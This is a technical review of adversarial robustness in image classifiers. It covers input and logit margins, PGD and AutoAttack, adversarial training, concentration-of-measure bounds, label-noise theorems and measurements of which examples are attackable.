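# Unequal vulnerability to adversarial attack across training examples and classes

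## What it means for one example to be more vulnerable than another

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a sentence. Modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled training examples. They can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs with adversarial perturbations, which are deliberate alterations, often too slight for a person to see. Researchers usually report a classifier's resistance as the share of test inputs that survive an attack, but this average hides a lot of variation. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026), a paper on attacks that make people vanish from the output of object detectors, notes in its review of earlier work that vulnerability can differ substantially from one input to the next. It is harder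 to say how concentrated the weakness is and what a defender should do about the weakest inputs, and answering those questions requires some definitions.

### Margins and budgets

A neural-network classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Every possible image is a point in a space with one coordinate per pixel value, and the classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own predicted class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the prediction switches. An attacker starts from a correctly classified image and tries to cross the boundary with a small change. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, as measured by a norm. For images this is usually the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every pixel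 value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

The input margin of an image x is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, write it as the smallest size that a label-changing perturbation δ can have:

$$d(x)=\inf\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\}$$

An image is attackable if the classifier labels it correctly and its margin is no larger than ε. One example is more vulnerable than another if its margin is smaller. Both definitions depend on the classifier and the norm, so the same photograph may have a margin of 2 under one network and 12 under another. Computing the exact margin is generally intractable for deep networks, so researchers estimate it with attacks or use the logit margin instead, which is the score for the true class minus the highest score for any other class.

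Take ten test images whose input margins, in units of 1/255, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 20. The zero stands for an image that the classifier already gets wrong. Clean accuracy, the share of images classified correctly with no attack, is 9/10. Robust accuracy, the share still correct under attack, depends on the budget:

| Budget ε (in 1/255) | Attackable images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
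| 0 | 0 | 9/10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8/10 |
| 2 | 2 | 7/10 |
| 4 | 3 | 6/10 |
| 8 | 5 | 4/10 |
| 16 | 8 | 1/10 |

For the same classifier, a few images count as vulnerable at ε = 2 and half do at ε = 8. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robustness against ε for this reason, and *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) describes the resulting curve as the distribution of distances from the data to the decision boundary. The later paper also shows that a single budget can mislead. In its constructed example, one classifier makes no errors at ε but errs on every input at 2ε, while another errs on half the inputs at both budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) again argues for reporting the whole curve. The idea applies to text too, where distance can't be measured in pixels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue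 Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, divide a sentence's margin by how far a paraphrase can push it towards the boundary per unit of budget. The share of attackable sentences is then the share whose adjusted margin falls below the budget.

The share of attackable images is seldom small for real image classifiers at the usual budgets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 98 defended models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At ε = 8/255, their mean clean accuracy is 87.49% and their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%, so about a third of all test images are attackable. The most robust model scores 93.6% and 75.28%, so about 18% of images are still attackable. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, an attack succeeds on just over half of the images that the average defended model classifies correctly. A network with no defence may have no robust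 images at this budget, and then there is little to learn from asking which examples are vulnerable.

The budget is supposed to be small enough that the true label stays the same, and at 8/255 it mostly does. In a small human study reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), around 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their label.

### How an attack searches and how a defence trains

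The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on perturbed inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the true label, and L for the loss, which grows as the network puts less probability on the true label. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most on this one example. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep the average of those worst losses low.

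Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts at a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss. It moves every value one step of size α in that direction. If a value has now strayed more than ε from the original, the attack pulls it back to the limit (this is the "projection"), and then it repeats the whole procedure from the new point:

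$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, the attack used in training took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, so that it may range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. After the last step, the training procedure updates the weights on the perturbed image as it would on an ordinary training example. The next time the image is used, the attack starts again against the new weights.

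Robust accuracy measured this way is only as reliable as the attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. An attack may fail because the example's margin exceeds ε or because the search got stuck. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many such search failures to PGD's fixed step size and to its usual loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when the network is very confident.

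AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The AutoAttack paper also reports that two attacks can leave a model with similar robust accuracy but succeed on different images. This matters for work on single examples, because a list of vulnerable examples made with one attack may partly reflect what that attack is good at. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, so *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard that uses it,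 invites attacks tailored to a particular defence where this seems to have happened.

### When a few examples can dominate

Robust error, the complement of robust accuracy, is a count. With n test images it equals

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\}$$

where the indicator is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use the same measure for a whole distribution of inputs and note that it splits into ordinary errors plus correctly classified inputs that an attack can flip. For the ten images at ε = 8 that is 1/10 + 5/10. Each attackable image adds exactly 1/10. The image with margin 1 adds no more than the image with margin 7, although it is much easier to attack. So when errors are what counts, a few examples can make up most of the adversarial risk only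 if the attackable set is itself small. (The count is equally indifferent to whether the attackable images all belong to one class or one group of people.)

Training uses the loss, to which two examples can contribute unequally even when they count equally as errors. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, a network gives the true label a probability of 0.4 for one attacked image and 0.01 for another. Both images are misclassified, but under the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, the first contributes 0.92 and the second 4.6.

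Examples also differ in how strongly they pull on the weights during training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear two-class model in which the size of an example's gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(d), where d is its distance from the boundary and σ is the logistic function. For two inputs of equal length at distances 1 and 5, the factors are 0.27 and 0.007. If an attack moves both one unit closer, they become 0.50 and 0.018. The difference nearly doubles, consistent with the paper's theorem that adversarial training widens the gap in pull between near and far examples. But the ratio falls from about 40 to about 28, so it is less clear that the near example dominates more than before. Both measures describe influence on training, which may or may not correspond to the number of errors on test images.

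A few examples can also dominate because the attacker picks them. The usual measure assumes an attacker who receives an image at random, and at ε = 2 this attacker causes an error on three of the ten images. An attacker free to choose the starting image takes the one with margin 1, or submits the one that is already wrong, and succeeds every time. If the attacker selects image i with probability qᵢ, the expected error is the sum of the qᵢ over the images that are wrong or attackable. Random selection sets every qᵢ to 1/10, and free choice puts all the weight on the weakest image. The two attackers give a defender different incentives. Suppose that at ε = 8 a better defence raises the margins of 6 and 7 to 9. Robust accuracy rises from 4/10 to 6/10, a large gain by the standards of the field, but an attacker who can choose the image still succeeds every time.

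Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that whether a realistic attacker can choose which example to attack depends on the application. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get that match past the copyright filter and cannot swap it for an easier video. A spammer who wants any message to get through can try different ones until one works. Much of the literature on defences assumes that the attacker has no such choice.

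*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) measured how much an attacker gains by choosing which images to attack first. The attacker could query the network but not see inside it, and needed ten successes from 1,000 images against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Attacking the images in random order took 25,005 queries on average. Starting with the images that looked weakest from the model's own scores took 1,070, most of which were presumably used to score every image once. An attacker who knew in advance which images needed the fewest queries would have used 34. In a related test, an attacker who first practised on other networks, and began with the images that had been easiest to attack there, needed about 20 queries for ten successes, close to the minimum possible with perfect knowledge. The advantage depends on being able to tell which images are weak. On a standard ImageNet model, the first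 success took more queries when images were ranked by the model's scores (32,490) than when they were attacked in random order (22,178).

### Boundary examples and hard examples

Two kinds of training example come up constantly in this literature, and papers do not always distinguish them. A boundary example is one that the classifier gets right with a small input margin. Studies differ on how small the margin must be. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) count an example only if an attack succeeds on it with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size, and none of the ten images would meet that criterion.

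A hard example is a training example that the model keeps getting wrong or learns late. A photograph of a truck with the label "cat" is hard, yet it may lie deep inside the truck region, far from any boundary. An image that the network learns in the first few passes over the data may stay close to the boundary until training ends. Hard examples and examples near the boundary can overlap, but the extent has to be measured, and evidence about one set may not apply to the other. The two are easy to conflate. Lee and colleagues define a hard example in their theorem by its distance to the boundary, but in their experiments they select hard examples by the errors that a model accumulates during training.

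### Three claims about "a few examples"

The claim that adversarial vulnerability is due to a few examples can mean at least three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Unequal vulnerability can mean that few inputs are attackable. We can check this for a trained classifier by counting the inputs whose margins fall within a given attack budget ε. For the ten images, the claim is true at ε = 1 and false at ε = 8.

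Unequal vulnerability can mean that a small number of training examples cause the vulnerability. Testing this involves removing the suspected examples, or changing how the network learns from them, then retraining and checking whether margins grow on other examples. Counting attackable test images is not enough, because those images played no part in training. A handful of mislabelled photographs could in principle shrink the margins of thousands of test images. It is just as possible for a small group of images to be attackable because of the training set as a whole.

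Unequal vulnerability can also mean that defence effort is most effective on a few examples, which need not be the most vulnerable ones. At ε = 8, the image with margin 7 needs a little over one more unit to become robust, and the image with margin 1 needs more than seven. If each unit of margin took the same effort to add, a defender trying to raise robust accuracy would start with the margin-7 image and leave the weakest until last. But if the attacker chooses the targets, the defender gains nothing until every weak image is safe. The calculation is harder for real networks because all examples share the same weights, so moving the boundary away from one image can bring it closer to another. Wang and colleagues list some training methods that give boundary examples more weight and others that reduce their weight or perturb them less.

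## What theorems say about where adversarial risk lies

Theorems are relevant to two of the three claims, namely that few inputs are attackable and that few training examples cause the vulnerability. These theorems are exact, but most assume the data has properties that photographs may lack.

### The exact split

For the ten images at ε = 8, robust error was one ordinary error plus five attackable images. The same sum works for any classifier and any distribution of inputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote it for two classes, with labels y = −1 and y = +1 and a classifier that predicts the sign of a score f(x):

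$$\underbrace{P[\exists x':\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon,\ f(x')y\le 0]}_{\text{robust error}}=\underbrace{P[f(x)y\le 0]}_{\text{ordinary error}}+\underbrace{P[f(x)y>0,\ x\text{ within }\varepsilon\text{ of the boundary}]}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

Boundary error is the share of inputs that are attackable, so all the risk that an attack adds lies within ε of the decision boundary. This follows from the definitions alone and does not determine how much of the data lies there. The same is true within each class, but one class may have a much larger share of its data near the boundary than another.

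An example from the same paper shows that closeness to the decision boundary does not always separate vulnerable inputs from the rest. The inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating true labels. A classifier that matches these labels has no ordinary error, but its boundary error is 100% because every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always outputs +1 has no boundary and is wrong on half the inputs. Its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible here.

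Zhang, Xing and colleagues based a defence called TRADES on this split. One part of its training loss rewards correct predictions on unperturbed inputs, another penalises predictions that change under attack, and a weight balances the two.

### How much of the data a boundary exposes

Zhang, Peng and Yang work with a slightly different quantity, which they call the boundary susceptibility probability. Write r for the attack radius, which is the budget ε measured as straight-line distance. The boundary susceptibility probability of a classifier f is the chance that a random input has a different prediction within reach:

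$$B_r(f)=P\{\exists x':\|x'-x\|_2\le r,\ f(x')\ne f(x)\}$$

Unlike boundary error, it includes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, so it depends only on where the boundary and the inputs lie, not on the inputs' labels.

Their theorem compares a classifier f with the Bayes classifier, which uses the true probabilities to pick the more likely label for each input. Even the Bayes classifier makes errors if some inputs have uncertain labels. Let ℰ₀ be the ordinary error of f minus that of the Bayes classifier, and let ℰᵣ be the robust error of f minus the Bayes classifier's ordinary error. They prove that ℰᵣ is at most the sum of ℰ₀ and the boundary susceptibility probability, and at least half that sum.

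The proof takes one input at a time. If every point within the attacker's reach has the same prediction, the attacker can't change the prediction, so the excess error is the ordinary one. If both predictions are within reach, the attacker can cause an error whatever the true label is, so the error probability is 1. The Bayes classifier's error probability at that input is between 0, when the label is certain, and 1/2, when both labels are equally likely, so the excess is between 1/2 and 1. This range gives the factor of two. Averaging over all inputs gives both bounds.

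If inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, each boundary point exposes the inputs within a distance r on either side. Together, k boundary points expose a share 2kr of the inputs, provided they are more than 2r apart and at least r from the ends. At r = 0.01, one boundary point exposes 2% of inputs and ten expose 20%. In more dimensions, the surface area of the boundary takes the place of k. The share of inputs that can be attacked therefore depends on how much boundary the classifier has and how densely the data sit around it.

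For a fixed classifier with a simple boundary, the share of examples within attack radius r of the boundary grows in proportion to r. The lowest achievable risk can scale differently because the best classifier can change with r. Suppose the likelier label switches back and forth over short stretches of the input space. For each stretch, a classifier can ignore the switch or follow it. Ignoring it adds some ordinary errors, but few if the stretch is short and its labels are nearly random. Following it adds boundary, which exposes a probability mass of about r. The best classifier chooses whichever option adds less risk. As r shrinks, it follows finer switches and so has more boundary, and the total of added errors and exposed mass falls more slowly than r.

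How quickly the unavoidable damage shrinks with the attack radius r depends on two features of the data: how smoothly the label probability varies in its roughest direction (β, higher for smoother) and how rare it is to find inputs whose labels are nearly coin tosses (α, higher for rarer). If αβ is below 1, the worst-case damage grows as a fractional power of the radius, $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$. With β = 1 and α = 1/2 the power is 3/4, so an attacker with one-sixteenth of the radius still does one-eighth of the damage. If αβ is above 1, the damage is proportional to r. If αβ is exactly 1, it is also proportional to r, but with an extra logarithmic factor when β is above 1. Zhang, Peng and Yang proved that no method can beat these rates across the whole class of distributions, even a method that knows the distribution exactly. The rates leave out constants, and the proofs assume that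 inputs fill a cube with no empty regions, which is almost certainly false for photographs.

A classifier that minimises robust error will therefore misclassify some small pockets, because doing so keeps the boundary away from their neighbours. One of the paper's simulations, with 400 training points, compared choosing the amount of smoothing by ordinary validation error with choosing it by validation error under attack. As the radius grew, the susceptible share rose sharply under the first rule and stayed much lower under the second, which modestly increased ordinary error. This also bears on the third claim, since a defence that tries to protect every boundary example may move the classifier away from the best robust solution.

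### When almost every input is close to an error

With evenly spread inputs on a line, a short boundary leaves most inputs safe. In many dimensions this intuition can fail badly. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, start from a classifier's error region, the set of inputs that it gets wrong, and expand it to take in every point within a distance b. The mass of the expanded region is the adversarial risk at budget b. (Under this definition the classifier has to be wrong about the perturbed input itself. Zhang, Xing and colleagues compare its prediction with the label of the original input. The two agree as long as perturbations are too small to change the true label.)

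Their theorem applies to spaces with a property called concentration of measure, which means that nearly all of the mass lies close to any set that holds at least half of it. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, and let b be a distance large enough that more than 99% of the mass lies within b of any such set. If at least half of all inputs were farther than b from every error, then more than 99% of inputs would lie within b of that half. Those would have to include some errors, which contradicts the assumption that every error is farther away than b. So more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Because these inputs also hold at least half the mass, more than 99% of all inputs lie within b of one of them, and therefore within 2b of an error.

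The Gaussian case puts numbers on this. Take inputs with 3,072 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. Put all the errors in a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut, that holds 1% of the mass. The cut is 2.33 from the median point, and 99% of points are within 4.65 of it. The typical length of an input is √3072, or about 55, so nearly every input can reach an error by a move of about 8% of its own length. No other arrangement of the errors would be safer. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, state and extend, an error region of mass p expands under straight-line distance to at least

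$$\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+b)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A half-space attains this minimum exactly.

The distance of 4.65 does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical length of an input does. In 12 dimensions that length is about 3.5, so a move of 4.65 could hardly count as a small perturbation. The same geometry affects the boundary term. A single flat boundary through the centre of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian makes nearly every input susceptible, because 98% of the mass lies within 2.33 of it, which is about 4% of the typical length.

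The amount of unavoidable vulnerability depends heavily on the choice of norm. Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.084, which is the change per coordinate when a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.65 is spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates. If the boundary of the error region runs diagonally, so that every coordinate counts equally, the region still expands from 1% to 99% of inputs. If the boundary depends on only one coordinate, the region grows from 1% to about 1.25%. Prescott and colleagues proved that the one-coordinate boundary is the safest arrangement under the ℓ∞ norm. For Gaussian data, concentration therefore forces only a small amount of vulnerability under this norm, which is the one most often used for images.

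Other spaces have the same property. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody take a bound from earlier work that applies when inputs have independent components and an attack is measured by how many components it changes. The bound gives the number of changes that is enough for an attack to succeed. With 10,000 components and a 1% error rate, changing 304 components is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs.

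### Are real images concentrated?

The impossibility results need data that are well spread out. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approached the question from the other side and asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. In n dimensions, with inputs inside a ball of radius 1 and a straight-line budget ε, at least one class must have nearly all its mass in a tiny part of the region that the classifier assigns to it. The part's share of the region's volume is at most of the order of e^(−nε). For 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 0.1, that is about 10⁻¹³³. (The paper calls such data "concentrated", which is confusing, because data packed into a tiny volume are the kind that can escape concentration of measure.)

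A robust classifier exists if the classes occupy regions that stay almost entirely separate even after an expansion of 2ε. Small volume alone is not enough, since two classes could be packed into the same small region. Pal and colleagues give an example on a high-dimensional sphere, with one class concentrated around a single point and the other spread over the rest. An earlier impossibility theorem does not rule out a robust classifier here, and a single flat cut provides one. The result guarantees only that a robust classifier exists, and training may not find it.

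Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, made the first systematic attempt to test whether images are spread out enough for the impossibility results to apply. They looked for a hypothetical error region that holds a given share of the images and grows as little as possible under attack. For the ℓ∞ norm, they clustered the most densely packed images, covered the clusters with boxes, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they found a region with 5.94% of test images that expanded to 18.13%. They then searched for a region holding roughly the share of images that a network trained by Mądry and colleagues misclassified without an attack. The best region expanded to 29.21%, while the network's adversarial risk was 52.96%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best region expanded to 8.28% and the network's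 adversarial risk was 10.70%, which suggested that concentration might explain most of the vulnerability there.

It does not, as a better search showed. Prescott and colleagues looked among half-spaces instead of boxes. They first tested the method on simulated Gaussian data with a known answer, where the smallest possible expansion was 84.13% and the search found 84.18%. The box method had found nothing useful on the same data. On real images the new regions barely grew:

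| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

Each figure after the arrow is an upper estimate of the vulnerability that concentration of measure makes unavoidable, so a better search could only lower the estimate. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on these datasets.

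One objection to this way of measuring is that the search can put errors wherever they expand least, which may be where no trained classifier ever makes them. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, proved that for two Gaussian clusters the least-expanding error region is a half-space at the far side of one cluster. The inputs there are the easiest to classify, and a sensible classifier would get them right.

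They therefore required the hypothetical errors to fall on images whose labels people disagree about as much as they do for the images that real robust models misclassify. The required score was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means that every annotator chose the official label and 1 means that some other label was equally popular. For models with at least 8% clean error on CIFAR-10, this requirement lowered the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%. The most robust model in Bunzel's more recent compilation reaches 75.28%, which closes over half of the gap between 66% and 82%, although its clean error is slightly below the 8% assumed in the estimate.

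I read these measurements as good evidence that existing classifiers on CIFAR-10 are more vulnerable than the spread of the images requires.

How many inputs are attackable then depends mostly on where training puts the decision boundary, and has to be measured on trained classifiers.

### Mislabelled training points

The second claim is about training examples, and wrong labels are the natural suspects. Large networks can fit every label in their training set, including the wrong ones, and often still do well on ordinary test images. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved that fitting wrong labels exactly has a cost under attack. Suppose that each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that cover all possible inputs. If the number of training examples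 m satisfies

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training set exactly has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4. The architecture and the training method make no difference.

The proof is a covering argument. At least one of the two classes holds half or more of the mass, and N balls of radius ε/2 cover that class. The balls that each hold less than 1/(2N) of the class together hold less than half of it, so the remaining balls hold at least half of the class, which is at least a quarter of all inputs. Each remaining ball has enough mass that, with m examples, it almost certainly contains a mislabelled training point. The classifier has fitted that wrong label, and any two points in the ball are at most ε apart, so an attacker can move any input of this class in the ball onto the mislabelled point.

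In one dimension, a few mislabeled examples can expose every input to attack. If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, all with the same true label, and the attack budget is 0.1, ten balls cover the interval. With 10% label noise and 95% confidence, the theorem then requires about 4,800 examples, about 480 of them mislabeled. Five mislabeled examples at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would be enough to expose the whole interval, because each exposes a fifth of it.

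For images, the theorem requires an impossibly large sample because N grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Paleka and Sanyal estimate roughly 10⁷⁸⁴ examples for MNIST at a budget of 0.2. Counting the cubes exactly gives 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is still far more than a training set of 50,000. Real images do not fill the whole cube, and a version of the theorem applies to any dense part of the data. If a fifth of all inputs fell within a single ball, about 1,500 examples with 10% noise would guarantee an adversarial risk of 5%. But low dimension alone does not seem to be enough to make the theorem apply in practice, because the data would need fewer than two dimensions to match the effect of noise on a CIFAR-10 network.

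A better proof could not lower the number without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show that on a sphere in d dimensions, a classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples exactly and still have almost no adversarial risk. The classifier gives the true answer everywhere except at the mislabelled points. This works because random points on the sphere are so far apart that hardly any input lies near a mislabelled one. In 3,072 dimensions, the result holds for about 19 trillion examples.

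Label noise harms real networks trained on ordinary amounts of data, probably because the exceptions they learn to fit wrong labels extend beyond the mislabelled points. In a constructed example with data on a line in the plane, Paleka and Sanyal compare classifiers that make an exception only at each mislabelled point with classifiers whose exceptions widen just off the line. With the second kind, a few wrong labels make a constant share of the data vulnerable, because an attacker can move an example off the line into the wider region. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that simple neural networks behave similarly, and that the sample size needed for this effect grows only polynomially with dimension.

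The effect of label errors on robustness depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. In the same paper, human annotators mislabeled about 9% of CIFAR-10 images and 40% of CIFAR-100 images. Networks trained to fit these labels exactly were more robust on both datasets than networks trained on random label errors at the same rates. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, so correcting the human errors would have improved robustness only slightly.

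Their explanation is that people mostly mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours that a bad label could expose to attack. A bad label in a dense cluster would expose many more inputs. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did have higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an example left out of its training. These networks had ordinary training, and memorising hard examples during adversarial training may have different effects.

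Correctly labelled examples can also do damage if an attacker chooses them. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody applied their concentration argument to training sets, treating each example as one component. Suppose a deterministic learning method, trained on 50,000 independently sampled examples, misclassifies a particular test image 1% of the time. Their bound implies that, for 99% of such training sets, an attacker could cause that error by replacing at most 679 examples with other correctly labelled ones. The result gives no reason to think that an ordinary dataset already contains a small group of examples responsible for most of its vulnerability.

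## Measurements of single examples in trained classifiers

Researchers estimate how many inputs are attackable by measuring trained classifiers one example at a time. They use bounds and proxies for the input margin, and the estimate depends partly on which ones they choose.

### Bounds on the margin

A successful attack gives an upper bound on an image's margin. If a change of 7/255 flips the label, the margin is at most 7/255, though the search may have missed a smaller change that also works. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation up to some size, say 3/255, can flip the label. An image with both results is attackable at a budget of 8/255 and safe at 2/255, but its status at 5/255 is unknown.

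Certificates are hard to obtain for the networks that matter most here. Ngnawé and colleagues note in their review that exact methods are practical only for networks with up to about 100,000 activations, the outputs of individual units. Faster methods are conservative, so they may fail to certify an image that is safe, and they still work poorly on the wide residual networks common on leaderboards. Nearly all the figures below therefore come from attacks, which err only by missing a vulnerability. Such misses make an example look safer than it is and the attackable set look smaller.

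To estimate margins on the CIFAR datasets, Ngnawé and colleagues used an attack called FAB, which searches for the nearest point with a different label, with no fixed limit on distance. As a check, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. The totals agree well, but the two methods may have picked out different images.

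### When the logit margin ranks examples correctly

Running an attack on every image is slow, whereas the logit margin comes free with the prediction. There is a geometric reason to expect it to work. A network first turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of them. In the space of features, the boundary between classes i and j is therefore flat, and the distance to it is

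$$\frac{f_i-f_j}{\|w_i-w_j\|}$$

where f is a class's logit and w its list of weights. If the weights of every pair of classes are about equally far apart, the logit margin ranks images by their distance to the boundary in feature space. Dividing by the exact distances between weights improved the results only slightly.

But the attacker moves pixels and not features, and two images could swap places between the two spaces. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if this never happens, that is, if for any two images

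$$d(x_1)\le d(x_2)\iff m(x_1)\le m(x_2)$$

where d is the input margin and m the logit margin. They proved that margin consistency is exactly the condition under which, for every budget ε, some cut-off on the logit margin separates the attackable images from the rest without error.

Suppose three images have input margins of 3, 6 and 9 and logit margins of 1.2, 2.5 and 4.1. At ε = 8, a logit-margin cut-off of 2.5 separates the attackable images from the robust one, because 2.5 is the logit margin of the attackable image farthest from the boundary. If the last two logit margins were swapped, so that the image at distance 6 had 4.1 and the image at distance 9 had 2.5, any cut-off high enough to include the attackable image at distance 6 would also include the robust one at distance 9. The proof works the same way for any pair in the wrong order, because one can always choose a budget between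 their input margins.

Real networks are only approximately consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues measured how well the two margins agree using Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that both margins rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 means that the margins agree on the order of about seven pairs in eight. Of 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks, 17 scored between 0.68 and 0.82, and all 13 CIFAR-100 networks scored between 0.74 and 0.85. Five ImageNet networks, tested on 1,000 images each, scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

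This is accurate enough to rank a test set and to estimate some totals. The researchers attacked only 500 images to set a cut-off, and could then estimate the robust accuracy of these 17 CIFAR-10 networks to within about three percentage points. It is less reliable for classifying single images. A cut-off that flags 95% of the images that can be successfully attacked at 8/255 also flags between 13% and 33% of the robust ones.

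The other two CIFAR-10 networks had τ values of 0.28 and 0.43. For them, the same 95% standard flags over 80% of robust images, and the estimates of robust accuracy are off by 15 and 11 points. Both networks were trained with methods that directly enlarge input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues do not give this as the cause, and two networks are limited evidence, but it is a reason for caution about any defence that uses the logit margin to weight training examples, because the training itself might make the logit margin an unreliable proxy.

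A small additional network, trained on the features and estimated margins of 5,000 examples, partly fixed this problem by raising τ to 0.57 and 0.62. In a network with weak consistency, the correlation also varied a lot between classes, so comparing classes by their logit margins could be misleading.

### Do networks and attacks agree on the weak examples?

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, defined vulnerability across several networks, because it would make little sense to call examples in a dataset vulnerable if different networks had entirely different weak images. They called an image attackable for one network if its estimated margin, the size of the change needed to fool that network, was below a low threshold. They called it robust if the margin was above a much higher threshold, and neither if it fell in between. An image is universally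 attackable if it is attackable for every network in the set. With an attackability threshold of 0.05, an image with margins of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 on three networks is universally attackable, but it would not be if the third margin were 0.06.

They used four image classifiers with different architectures (VGG, ResNeXt, DenseNet and Wide ResNet), all with ordinary training, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They first measured perturbation size with FGSM, an attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. On three of the networks, they ranked the images again with five other attacks, including PGD. The rank correlations with FGSM ran from 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. These correlations are consistent with Croce and Hein's observation that two attacks can have similar success rates but succeed on different images, because small changes in rank near the perturbation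 budget change which images count as attackable but leave the overall order much the same.

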